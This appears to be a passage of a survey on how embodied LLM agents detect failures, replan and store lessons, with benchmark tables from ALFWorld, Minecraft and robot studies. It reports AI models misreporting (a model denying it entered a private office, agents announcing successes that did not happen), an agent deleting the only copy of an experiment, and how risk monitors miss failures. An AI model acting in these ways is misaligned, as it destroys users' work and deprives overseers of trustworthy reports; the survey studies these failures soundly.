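Suppose the instruction is to put lettuce on the table where the microwave is, and the plan says to put it on the countertop. The agent can do that without any error. But GraphThink keeps a record of how the relevant objects are arranged, and if the record shows the microwave on a side table, the planner can correct the destination at its next check. The planner ignores minor problems such as bumping into furniture, which the controller handles.

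On 821 ALFRED tasks in unfamiliar rooms, the results were:

| When GraphThink replans | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Never | 59.82% |
| After action errors only | 64.25% |
| After completed subtasks only | 64.10% |
| After both | 68.72% |

Each trigger alone adds a little over four points, and together they add almost nine, so they seem to catch mostly different mistakes. A system that waits for something to fail would miss about half of the benefit.

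### Checking while a skill is still running

A robot that drops a box at the start of a walk across the room may not detect the drop until it arrives. *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by having the language model write constraints along with each skill. When the robot carries a box to a table, for example, the constraint is that it is still holding the box. A vision-language model checks the constraints every 0.2 seconds, answering yes or no in less than 0.1 seconds. If the answer is no, the robot abandons the skill and the language model replans.

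The researchers compared this with Inner Monologue, which gets feedback only when a skill ends. They also ran a version of Inner Monologue with perfect feedback, which separates the effect of checking earlier from the effect of checking more accurately. These are the results for a simulated humanoid at the highest level of disturbance:

| Task | Inner Monologue | Inner Monologue, perfect feedback | DoReMi | DoReMi, fine-tuned VLM |
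|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 40% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Move a box | 46% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Collect food | 21% | 96% | 37% | 91% |

Early checks were essential for avoiding obstacles, because by the end of the skill the robot has already hit something. For moving the box, late but perfect feedback worked just as well, since the robot can pick up a dropped box at any time, but it took 61 seconds on average compared with 37 for the fine-tuned DoReMi. The VLM's accuracy mattered most for collecting food, which involves many objects. Fine-tuning the VLM on just 128 labelled images raised success from 37% to 91%.

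On a real humanoid, the fine-tuned version of DoReMi completed 90% of food-collecting runs and 80% of block-stacking runs. Without fine-tuning, DoReMi completed 20% of both, hardly better than Inner Monologue's 20% and 10%. Frequent checks evidently help little if the robot can't rely on the answers.

### Telling "not yet" from "gone wrong"

A subgoal may be unfinished because the robot is still working on it or because something has gone wrong. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ProLoop*, published in October, built a system that distinguishes these cases after every action. A language model first turns the current subgoal into a list of conditions. For "heat the mug", one condition is that the mug is heated. The system also keeps a record of what it knows about the environment, and a small trained classifier compares each condition with that record. The result is one of three relations:

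- *Supported*: the record shows that the condition holds.
- *Unresolved*: the condition isn't established yet, but nothing conflicts with it. The mug's temperature may simply be unknown.
- *Contradicted*: the record conflicts with the condition, for example because it lists the mug as cooled.

If every condition is supported, the subgoal is complete, and the system summarises what happened and moves on to the next subgoal. If any condition is contradicted, or the environment has just rejected an action, the system adds a description of the problem to the prompt and the model tries to fix the problem without changing the subgoal. Otherwise, the system does not intervene. For example, trying to put a mug into a closed microwave would trigger a correction immediately, but walking towards the microwave would not.

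Zou and colleagues tested ProLoop on the 134 ALFWorld tasks and allowed every method at most 30 actions per task. The figures for actions and tokens are for Qwen3-14B.

| Method | Success, Qwen3-14B | Success, GPT-5.6 | Actions per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without reasoning | 57.71% | 84.33% | 20.61 | 31,676 |
| ReAct | 83.58% | 87.06% | 14.98 | 54,713 |
| HiAgent (subgoals with summaries) | 69.90% | 89.30% | 17.25 | 35,950 |
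| AdaPlanner (revises plans after feedback) | 75.62% | 92.54% | 17.29 | 8,422 |
| ProLoop | 96.52% | 97.51% | 10.14 | 25,191 |

With Qwen3-14B, ProLoop improves on ReAct by 12.94 percentage points, or 15.5% in relative terms, though the paper describes the improvement as 12.94%. The reported 32.3% reduction in actions is relative. With GPT-5.6, ProLoop's lead over the best alternative shrinks to 4.97 points, or about seven tasks.

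Most of the gain seems to depend on the trained classifier. When the language model judged the conditions instead, success with Qwen3-14B fell to 86.57%, only three points above ReAct. The classifier was trained on labelled ALFWorld runs in other rooms, while ReAct had no comparable training. A specialised progress checker can therefore work very well in the environment it was trained on, but these results don't show how much of the gain would carry over to another environment.

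The classifier probably helped mainly by improving timing. When the language model determined whether a subgoal was complete, it moved on too early 16.08% of the time and at the right moment 68.70% of the time. ProLoop moved on at the right moment 98.66% of the time and never too early. On a physical two-armed robot, it completed 18 of 20 runs of making breakfast or tidying a table, though that test had no baseline.

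### When to check and what a check costs

The methods differ a lot in how often they check and in what they need in order to do so.

| System | When it checks | What the feedback requires |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Monologue | after each skill | a success detector and a list of objects |
| ReAct | after each action | a written observation and more text to generate |
| CAPE | when an action is impossible | written preconditions, and about one extra correction per plan |
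| LLM-Planner | after a failure or a long delay | an object detector, and about seven language-model calls per task |
| REPLAN | after a failure, or when the plan needs information | several VLM answers per question |
| DoReMi | every 0.2 seconds | a fast VLM, fine-tuned for complex scenes |
| ProLoop | after each action | a classifier trained for the environment |
| GraphThink | after unresolved errors and completed subtasks | a VLM to record the scene, and a language-model call |

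Detecting a problem usually takes much less computation than working out what to do about it. DoReMi calls the language model again only when a constraint fails, and it can check constraints five times a second because its VLM outputs only yes or no. ProLoop likewise leaves routine checks to its classifier, which helps explain why it used less than half as many tokens as ReAct even though it checked every action. AdaPlanner used a third as many tokens as ProLoop, so it may be the better choice where saving tokens matters more than avoiding failures.

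Replanning also takes time, and the robot may have to wait. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) found that on easy navigation tasks, repeated replanning increased overhead far more than it improved the results. On a harder manipulation task, every method in one comparison succeeded, but the methods differed in delays and missed deadlines. For a simple task, such as crossing an empty room, a robot probably doesn't need to reconsider its plan at every step.

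### Feedback or extra attempts?

Closed-loop systems usually get more attempts than open-loop ones, and extra attempts can help even if the planner learns nothing from them. Some of Inner Monologue's improvement over SayCan in the kitchen may have come just from trying again. A fairer baseline would have repeated skills without knowing whether they had worked. REPLAN and GraphThink also lack such a control.

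The resampling test in CAPE is better evidence, since the method with the most attempts and no information did badly. DoReMi's tests with a simulated arm are also useful evidence, because every method had the same 20 seconds per task. The arm had to stack blocks while the researchers made it misplace some and drop others. At the highest level of disturbance, Inner Monologue, which replanned using an unreliable VLM's descriptions of the scene, succeeded 34% of the time, about the same as the 33% from repeating each step until it worked. DoReMi reached 55%, partly because it could abandon a failed skill sooner and had more time left to recover.

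ProLoop's advantage can't come from extra actions, because all the methods had the same limit of 30 and ProLoop used the fewest.

Replanning also matters more when later steps depend on earlier ones. *Atomic Policy* removed replanning from a system that could still check whether each phase was complete. On tabletop tasks where a half-open drawer could spoil every later step, success fell from 64.0% to 17.8%. When the robot had to push five blocks, which are largely separate jobs, success fell only from 78.7% to 64.4%. Removing replanning takes away both the information and the chance to use it, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

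*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) comes closer to doing so. It tests planners for systems with several interacting machines, where a software tool tries to build a controller for each plan and reports any failure. One version sent failures back to the planner by the same routes but with less informative messages. Averaged over the tasks, it had the second-lowest success rate of the four versions, ahead of only the one that couldn't replan. Replanning therefore helped even with less informative messages, and it helped more when the messages were more informative.

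More informative feedback can also reduce the number of attempts a planner needs. In *Inhabitant* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 directs a simulated human body and revises its instructions after each try. With measurements of the body and the scene, it solved 95% of tasks. With images alone, it solved only two fewer tasks but needed about 50% more tries and caused roughly twice as many collisions. The images showed that a try had failed but not by how much. On a real robot, some of those extra tries could break objects such as a mug.

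A cleaner test would give every version the same failure and the same number of further attempts. VRL-Bench (2026) does this for computer tasks. All the methods share a first attempt, and if it fails, each continues from the same starting state with the same remaining budget. One method retries with no memory of the failure, so any advantage over it must come from what the other methods carry forward. Researchers could do something similar within a single household task by saving the simulator's state when the mug hits the closed door, then changing only the message the planner receives.

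## Why do agents that receive feedback still fail to recover?

Agents that receive feedback can still fail to recover if an error produces no signal or the signal is wrong. Even when the signal is correct, the agent may not act on it or may misidentify the cause of the error, or the damage may be impossible to repair.

| Where correction fails | Household example |
|---|---|
| The error produces no signal | The robot puts the mug in the wrong cabinet, and every command works |
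| The signal is wrong | The gripper closes beside the mug, but the detector reports a successful grasp |
| The agent misreads or ignores the signal | The robot learns that the microwave is closed and tries to put the mug in again |
| The diagnosis is wrong | The dishwasher won't close because a plate sticks out, and the robot pushes the door harder |
| The damage can't be undone | The robot correctly detects that it dropped the mug, but the mug is in pieces |

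### Errors that produce no signal

In *LoTa-Bench*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure the effect of replanning. Their planner chose skills for ALFRED tasks. When a skill failed, the replanning version added an explanation to the prompt, for example that an object wasn't visible because it was inside a container. Three worked examples showed the model how to respond. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 (2023), replanning raised the number of completed tasks from 45 to 50 out of 208. With the 13-billion-parameter version, the number fell from 44 to 37.

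With replanning, the larger model's success rate rose by 2.4 percentage points and the smaller model's fell by 3.4. Neither change is convincing. When Choi and colleagues gave the smaller model different random sets of worked examples, its success rate varied with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so the three extra examples might have had this much effect even if the models ignored the error messages.

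The researchers' analysis of 162 GPT-3 failures suggests another reason for the small gain. About 60% came from a bad plan or the wrong object, such as a pan instead of a pot. A robot can pick up a pan without an error, so nothing triggers replanning. Only 22% came from problems like reaching into a closed drawer or putting something on a full table, which are more likely to produce an error message.

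Much newer agents also fail without an obvious sign. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* covers 2,518 runs by models including Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. The agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data, and none of them controlled robots.

For the software and computer-use runs, people labelled every step as correct or incorrect. A step was an error if it met three conditions:

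1. The agent committed to a decision or action, and didn't just read something.
2. The decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time.
3. It led away from any path that could still solve the task.

Two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement on where the mistake occurred was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

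In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct by itself. This is partly because annotators didn't judge steps in hindsight. By the same rule, a robot that closes a cabinet on a cold mug makes no new mistake if it has good reason to think the mug is hot. Still, checking only the final action would miss most of these failures.

The type of feedback seems to matter more than whether the agent notices its error. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the problem and passing tests confirmed the repair. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. The researchers call these recovery results directional because the samples were smaller. A household robot is probably more like the computer-use agents, since it has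 no set of tests to check its work.

### Does one mistake cause the next?

The step labels also show that agents were more likely to get a step wrong when the previous step was wrong. In software work, 40.4% of steps after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of steps after a correct one. In computer use, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%.

It's tempting to conclude that one error makes the next 11 to 14 times more likely, but the same pattern can appear when errors have no effect on each other. Suppose 8% of runs are so hard that the agent gets half its steps wrong, while in the other 92% it gets 1% wrong. Assume that steps within a run are independent. Pooling all the runs gives

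P(wrong after correct) = (0.92 × 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.92 × 0.99 + 0.08 × 0.5) = 3.1%

P(wrong after wrong) = (0.92 × 0.01² + 0.08 × 0.5²) / (0.92 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.5) = 41%

These figures are almost the same as those for software. In this example, a wrong step is a sign that the agent is in a hard run, where the next step would probably have been wrong anyway.

Some real errors surely cause others. ChainSWE is better evidence because agents tried to fix the same bugs with and without their own earlier changes. The self-conditioning experiments are also better evidence because they altered the history directly. To test this for robots, researchers could restore a simulator to the same moment, introduce a mistake in half the runs, and compare what happens next.

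### How accurate are success detectors?

When the environment doesn't report an error, many systems use a vision-language model to check whether a skill worked. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

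The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, so it was wrong about once in four judgments. Detectors did best when an object's visible movement showed whether the task had succeeded. On assembly tasks, where success could depend on whether a part was fully seated, none scored above 0.60. A household robot would have the same difficulty judging whether a plug is fully in its socket.

All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. The specialised models might have learned peculiarities of their training data, such as one camera position or one way of staging a failure.

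*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a much better result for a specialised detector, 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new episodes. But those episodes all came from one robot model, the SO-101, so the two results are compatible. A company with one type of robot can probably train a good detector for it, but shouldn't expect that detector to work on other robots. FailBench also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, so 0.77 may understate what a current general model can do.

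Navasardyan and colleagues tried several cheap improvements:

- They cropped the video to the region that decides the outcome. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 judgments but spoiling 160.
- They took a majority vote of the three best detectors, which scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. This roughly tripled the cost.
- They increased reasoning effort, which didn't correct the detectors' bias towards reporting success. Wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning.

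A different kind of evidence, such as measurements from the robot, may help more than having a model judge the same images again. *MotorMind* tested general models on 240 questions about choosing actions, judging progress and recognising completion. Because the answers about progress and completion were unreliable, the system combines them with measurements from the robot. For example, a gripper that has closed completely isn't holding a mug, even if the camera image seems to show that it is.

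### Why a false success does more harm

Different detectors make different kinds of mistakes. Navasardyan and colleagues found that detectors tended to report success when the evidence was ambiguous, although they traced this in detail for only one model. *OSCAR* (2026) found the opposite for GPT-5, which recognised 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes in 100 clips of real robots.

For most household skills, GPT-5's bias toward falsely reporting failure is better than a bias toward falsely reporting success. A false report of failure makes the robot waste time repeating a skill that has already worked. But if a failed skill is reported as a success, the robot moves on and nothing prompts it to go back, so the rest of the plan may depend on a mug that it never picked up.

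Suppose a skill works with probability p, the detector calls a share a of failures successes, and it calls a share b of successes failures. The robot repeats the skill until the detector reports success. The chance that it then moves on with the skill undone is

(1 − p)a / [(1 − p)a + p(1 − b)]

The table uses p = 80% and GPT-5's error rates, then swaps the two rates. Both detectors have the same balanced accuracy, 0.78.

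| Detector | Failures called successes | Successes called failures | Skills left undone | All ten skills done | Attempts per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's rates | 10% | 34% | 3.6% | 69% | 1.8 |
| Rates swapped | 34% | 10% | 8.6% | 41% | 1.3 |

The stricter detector needs about 40% more attempts but completes far more ten-skill tasks. This assumes that every attempt starts fresh, that the detector's errors are independent and that repeating a skill is harmless. Repeating some skills does cause harm. If the detector wrongly reports that the soup hasn't been salted, the robot will salt it twice, and a second dose of medicine could be dangerous. Balanced accuracy is a poor guide to which detector a robot needs because it gives missed failures and false alarms equal weight.

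### Repeating an action that just failed

An agent can still respond badly to a correct failure report. Albinhassan and colleagues counted how often agents in VirtualHome requested the same action again right after it failed. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model did so 74.5% of the time and the 27-billion-parameter model 8.3%. Among runs with at least one failed execution, the smaller model eventually succeeded in 5.4% and the larger in 37.9%.

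Exact repetition is the easiest form of this problem to count, but agents also get stuck in loops. Training a model for embodied tasks evidently doesn't ensure that it learns from a failed action. In VirtualHome, one such model, R1.5, repeated the same failed request only 4.6% of the time, but in 58.0% of cases it got stuck in a loop, such as turning back and forth between the same views. Another, RoboBrain, repeated its request after 84.3% of failures in ALFWorld.

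*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines a possible cause. Most agent software keeps each action and its result in the prompt, so a failed command appears word for word, followed by a report that it failed, just before the model chooses again. A capable model can use the report to avoid the command, but a small one may copy the command instead, much as self-conditioned models continue a pattern of wrong sums.

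Loops are also associated with lower success in general. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) counted as a loop any sequence of three or more actions that appeared at least twice in a trial, and found a correlation of −0.69 between loops and success. Trials with noisier observations had fewer loops, perhaps because a changed observation can break the repetition. But a difficult task could cause both loops and failure, so the correlation with success doesn't show how much blocking repeated actions would help.

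Blocking every repeat would also rule out useful retries. A better rule might allow a limited number of retries for random errors, such as a slipped grip, but require a change of plan when feedback shows that a precondition is unmet. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025), which studied software agents, proposes a similar approach in which a separate controller interrupts loops and sends the problem either to a planner or to a tool that can fix a local fault. It doesn't measure how well this would work.

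### Finding the real cause

A failure often begins before the step where it becomes visible. In the runs from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, faulty actions were the most common type of mistake, but judge models classed only 35% of them as new errors and the rest as results of something earlier. They classed 69% of reasoning faults as new. The judges agreed only moderately on which errors were new, so these shares are rough.

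*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes the same difficulty after 123 rounds in which agents developed robot skills. It recommends checking whether a step could have succeeded from the state it started in. If the dishwasher door can't close over the protruding plate, the step that loaded the plate caused the failure. The paper also recommends giving the agent a record of what happened during a failed attempt, because agents told only that an attempt was rejected often restarted their designs from scratch. Both recommendations are based on what happened in the experiment, but it didn't test them separately.

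General models are not good at finding the first mistake in a run. When six of them read complete runs, the best identified the exact step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps about half the time, which could still help a person checking a run by hand.

The proposed remedy is Scout, a small verifier with 4 billion parameters. It learned from labelled runs to go through an agent's steps and judge each one. The researchers then had it choose the best of several finished runs for each task:

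| Test | Single attempt | Best run chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use (Terminal-Bench) | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| Software (SWE-bench) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| Biological data (BixBench) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Scout had no training on biological data, so the last row suggests that some of its skill transfers. But these results only show that it can choose among completed runs, not repair one. The researchers expect a verifier to catch mistakes during a run too, but they didn't test that. Repair matters for robots because a robot that overcooks an egg can't start again with the same egg, whereas a software agent can attempt a task five times from identical starting points and keep the best result.

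### Damage that can't be undone

The same study also checked runs for unsafe actions, including runs that had solved their task. It found 65 unsafe actions, of which none were necessary and 75% were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The test still scored the run as solved. A comparable household failure would be a robot throwing out someone's dinner to make room in the fridge.

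To avoid this kind of damage, a robot must predict an action's consequences, and current models often don't. *EnvTrap* (2026) rearranged scenes so that a previously safe movement became hazardous. The tested robot models often kept the same movement, even though they identified the target object correctly every time. For example, a robot might reach through a lit candle to get the correct mug.

Checking every step would be slow, but a simple rule shows where a check is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the planned action is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of a check that would catch the mistake. The robot should check when

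(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose the robot is 98% sure in each of two cases, and another look takes five seconds. If it wrongly thinks a mug is hot, it loses a minute reheating it, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 seconds and the check isn't worth it. If it is about to throw away an envelope whose contents would take ten hours to replace, the expected loss is 0.02 × 36,000 = 720 seconds, so even spending a minute asking the owner is worthwhile.

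A general model may not be reliable enough to make these checks alone. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand physical hazards and respond safely, using 1,092 single scenes and 540 longer sequences. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the general models compared, made fully correct decisions in 56.1% of the single scenes and 61.5% of the sequences.

### Knowing when to doubt and when to ask

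The rule for checking also needs a reliable estimate of p. One approach monitors the model that controls the robot, for example by reading its internal activity, and raises an alarm when a risk score passes a threshold. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, most such monitors set the threshold by *conformal prediction*, which needs only successful runs.

In its basic form, the designer takes the highest risk score from each of n successful runs and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 runs and α = 5%, it is the 95th-lowest score. A new successful run under the same conditions will set off the alarm at most 5% of the time.

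That guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. If failed runs have the same scores as successful ones, the monitor will miss about 95% of them. The guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same, but a robot in a home will encounter clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. Navasardyan and colleagues note that all of these make monitors based on internal activity less accurate.

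Once an alarm goes off, the robot can stop and ask a person, who may have information that no camera can supply. In Choi and colleagues' analysis, 19 of GPT-3's 162 failures came from ambiguous or incorrect instructions, such as asking for a "glass" when the task needed a cup. More feedback from the simulator wouldn't have revealed what the person meant. Choi and colleagues suggest that planners should ask for clarification, but didn't test this.

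### When the robot's own account is wrong

A person supervising a robot often relies on its reports, which can be false either because the robot misperceived what happened or because it had the right information but misreported it.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but in the simulation they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected it had.

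The office result is a case of misreporting. In some of the runs where Fable denied going in, it may have only suspected that it had, but then the honest answer would have been that it wasn't sure. Better vision wouldn't fix this. A person would need evidence independent of the model's account, such as a log of the robot's position. Better perception could keep the knife from the toddler if the model hadn't recognised the object or the child, but not if it had recognised both and handed the knife over anyway.

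Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the 30% and 62% figures don't estimate how often a household robot would do these things. The contrast with the text versions is more informative because it shows that an agent can answer well about a situation and still behave badly in it.

*SayDo* (2026) found a similar gap in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It found none in three closed-weight models, so the problem doesn't seem inherent in controlling a robot. The models in these tests mostly detected the hazard, which suggests that for them, too, better perception would solve only part of the problem. *SayDo* proposes a monitor that checks each command to pour or place something against the available records before the robot carries it out. Such a monitor could stop a robot from pouring a drink that contains an allergen even if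 the model had detected the allergy and still issued the command. It would have to be selective, though, because a robot that refuses too many harmless requests isn't much use.

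## Can an agent use lessons from one attempt in the next?

An agent that recovers from a mistake in one run may make the same mistake in the next, because a language model keeps nothing from a finished run unless the agent's software stores it. Researchers have tried four ways of storing information from one run for use in later ones.

| What the system stores | When the agent uses it | How a wrong lesson could spread |
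|---|---|---|
| A written reflection on why an attempt failed | at the next attempt at the same task | the model believes a wrong explanation and repeats it in its next reflection |
| A skill, usually a program that worked | when a new task resembles the skill's description | later programs call the faulty one |
| Changed instructions or tools around a fixed model | in every task the change covers | one bad rule affects all those tasks at once |
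| New weights, after further training | at every decision | the error can affect unrelated tasks, and nobody can simply delete it |

Much of the early work used games and text simulators, where an attempt costs little and a reset restores the starting conditions.

### Writing down what went wrong

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had a language model write itself a short note after each failed attempt. They tested this in ALFWorld with a ReAct agent based on GPT-3:

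1. The agent attempts the task, and the simulator reports if it completes it.
2. The attempt counts as failed if the agent keeps getting the same response to the same action for more than three cycles, or takes more than 30 actions.
3. The model reads the record of the failed attempt and writes down what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The simulator resets the room, and the agent tries again with its last three reflections in the prompt.

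Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks. An agent that got the same resets but wrote no reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds and ended with a success rate about 22 percentage points lower, so the gain didn't come just from trying again. Reflection removed almost all cases of a common error in which the agent acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up.

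The 130 tasks are a running total, so a task counts even if the agent failed it 11 times first. The agent also returned to the same room on each attempt. A reflection that the mug wasn't in any of the drawers saves a lot of searching in that room but doesn't help in another kitchen. Shinn and colleagues say that thorough searching over several attempts was one of the two main ways memory helped.

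Keeping only three reflections limits how long a wrong one can affect later attempts. But the model receives its old reflections as input when it writes a new one, so it could repeat a mistaken explanation indefinitely.

*Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) presents DEPS, a system that plays Minecraft. A language model writes a list of subgoals, and a trained controller carries them out with mouse and keyboard actions. When a subgoal fails, the system describes the player's situation in words, and the model explains the failure and writes a new plan. The model might explain that mining a certain ore requires an iron pickaxe and the player doesn't have one. The description and explanation stay in the prompt only until the episode ends, so DEPS corrects plans within a run but doesn't carry lessons into the next one.

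On 71 Minecraft tasks, DEPS succeeded 48.56% of the time, compared with 25.77% for Code as Policies and 21.64% for Inner Monologue. Part of that lead came from a trained selector, which estimates how long each possible subgoal would take and picks the quickest. Without it, DEPS scored 39.36%. The table shows the full system's results under different limits on how often it could replan.

| Tasks | No replanning | 1 round | 5 rounds | No set limit |
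|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic items, such as a wooden door | 28.6% | 50.6% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Hunting and cooking | 15.1% | 20.1% | 40.8% | 62.4% |
| Iron items, such as a sword | 0.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 12.6% |
| A diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Easy tasks gained most from the first few rounds, while iron items needed more than five. Each extra round adds both an attempt and an explanation, so these figures don't separate their effects.

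### Saving programs that worked

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built a Minecraft agent that keeps its successes. Voyager controls the player through Mineflayer, a software library for Minecraft bots, and works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits what the player owns and has already done, such as making a stone shovel.
2. The system finds the five saved skills whose descriptions are most relevant.
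3. GPT-4 writes a program, which can call those skills.
4. The program runs. The game may report that the player needs seven more iron ingots, or the code interpreter may report an error, such as a request for an "acacia axe", which Minecraft doesn't have.
5. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the task is done and, if not, suggests what to change.
6. If the task is done, the system saves the program under a description of what it does. After four unsuccessful rounds, it moves on to another task.

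In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. When the researchers replaced its choice of tasks with random ones, it found 93% fewer items, because many tasks came up before the player had what it needed to do them. Without the check in step 5, it found 73% fewer. Without the skill library, its progress levelled off later in the run. Voyager made diamond tools in one of three runs, and no other version or agent made any.

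The researchers then moved the player to a new world with an empty inventory and set four tasks that Voyager hadn't done before, such as making a compass. Voyager completed all 12 attempts. Without the library it completed 11, but it needed about 30 rounds of prompting per task instead of about 19. The library mostly saved time on tasks that GPT-4 could eventually work out without it. It also helped a weaker agent, AutoGPT, which completed none of the 12 attempts alone and four with Voyager's skills.

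Because new skills can call old ones, one faulty program could spoil many later ones. The main protection is the check before saving, which relies on a language model's judgement. In the one mistake the paper describes, the checker didn't recognise that spider string in the inventory meant the player had beaten a spider. That kind of error only wastes time, but approving a program that doesn't work would be worse, because later skills could call it.

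### Minecraft in 2026

Models have improved a lot since then. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents in a newly generated world with a single goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. In 27 hours and 14 minutes, the agents wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon. The model calls would have cost about $520 at introductory prices.

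The agents saved lessons as notes in a shared memory, including coordinates, dangers and rules for fighting the dragon. They also saved lessons as 42 helper functions, which they kept running on the game server between programs. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command, and a function that works around it appears in 655 later programs across all four agents.

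False reports entered the shared channel too. One agent burned to death while carrying twelve units of blaze powder, an ingredient the team needed, and one second later announced that it was returning with the powder. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. Another agent's program reported a success that hadn't happened, and the agent retracted the claim two minutes later. A wrong claim spreads faster when there are several agents, but there are also more chances to notice it.

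The agents learned some things slowly. They opened the portal to the dragon after 13 hours, but it took them until about hour 21 to work out that crystals on top of nearby pillars kept healing it, a basic fact about the game that was probably in the model's training data. The dragon killed them 69 times over the run. They could keep trying because a dead player comes back to life in its bed, losing only its belongings and some time.

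Models from 2026 do less well on other tests. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removed tasks that depend on special Minecraft knowledge and joined the rest into chains with unstated prerequisites, such as making a tool before mining something. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 77.69% of single tasks and 23.87% of chains of two to four tasks. If it had completed each task in a chain at the single-task rate, with independent errors, it would have completed about half of the chains.

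These results can't be ranked against each other, because the agents had different tools:

| Agent | How it acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DEPS (2023) | subgoals for a trained controller | a diamond in 0.59% of ten-minute runs |
| Voyager (2023) | programs, with ready-made control functions | diamond tools in one of three runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in MineExplorer (2026) | basic actions such as moving, placing and crafting | 23.87% of chained tasks |
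| Four Gemini 4 Argon agents (2026) | programs, with Mineflayer and automatic pathfinding | the dragon, in one run of 27 hours |

DEPS succeeded at getting a diamond 50% of the time in a text version of Minecraft that keeps the recipes and mining rules but needs no controller. It used the same planning method in the full game, so most of the failures there must have come from carrying out the plan.

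To measure what stored lessons contribute, researchers have to change the memory and nothing else, as the Voyager team did. Faldor and colleagues report a single run with no comparison, so we don't know how long the dragon would have survived against four agents without shared notes.

### Changing the instructions around a fixed model

*RoboFoundry* (Liang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and lets the model edit its instructions, its worked examples and the code that builds its prompts. After a failure, the model decides which of six abilities was at fault, such as perception, planning or memory retrieval, then proposes an edit and runs the task again. If the edit fixes the failure, the system keeps it for that task.

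Some edits then become general rules. In one household task, GPT-5.5 had to move cleanser from a sink to a sofa and kept trying to pick it up, although the simulator reported that the robot wasn't near enough. The resulting rule, which doesn't mention the cleanser or the sofa, is to trust feedback about distance over how things look in the image, and to move closer before trying again.

Before accepting a general rule, the system tests it on records of similar failures in other tasks. The model uses the rule to propose a repair for each failure, then judges whether that repair would address the problem as well as the one that actually worked. This takes less time than running the tasks again, but a rule can pass this check and still fail when the agent carries out a task. A person can also read the rule and delete it.

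These are the average success rates on EmbodiedBench's four environments:

| Model | Alone | With task-specific edits | With general rules as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.9% | 65.5% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.9% | – | 78.0% |

For GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus, the general rules contributed about half or more of the gain. But part of GPT-5.5's gain may have come from making up for the main test's 4,000-token context limit. With 16,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 63.4% alone and 71.7% with RoboFoundry, so the gain fell from 15.8 points to 8.3.

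### Training the model on its mistakes

*Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents Reflective Test-Time Planning, a method that updates the model's weights while the robot is still working. It uses three copies of one model, one to propose actions, one to predict how good they are, and one to evaluate them afterwards.

1. The first copy proposes several actions.
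2. The predictor writes a comment on each and scores it from 0 to 100, and the robot carries out the action with the highest score.
3. The judge assesses the result, using the views before and after and a signal of whether the action worked.
4. At certain points, such as when the robot leaves a room or keeps failing, the judge scores earlier actions again in the light of what has happened since.
5. Training then adjusts the first copy towards actions that scored well in hindsight, and the predictor towards the judge's later assessments.

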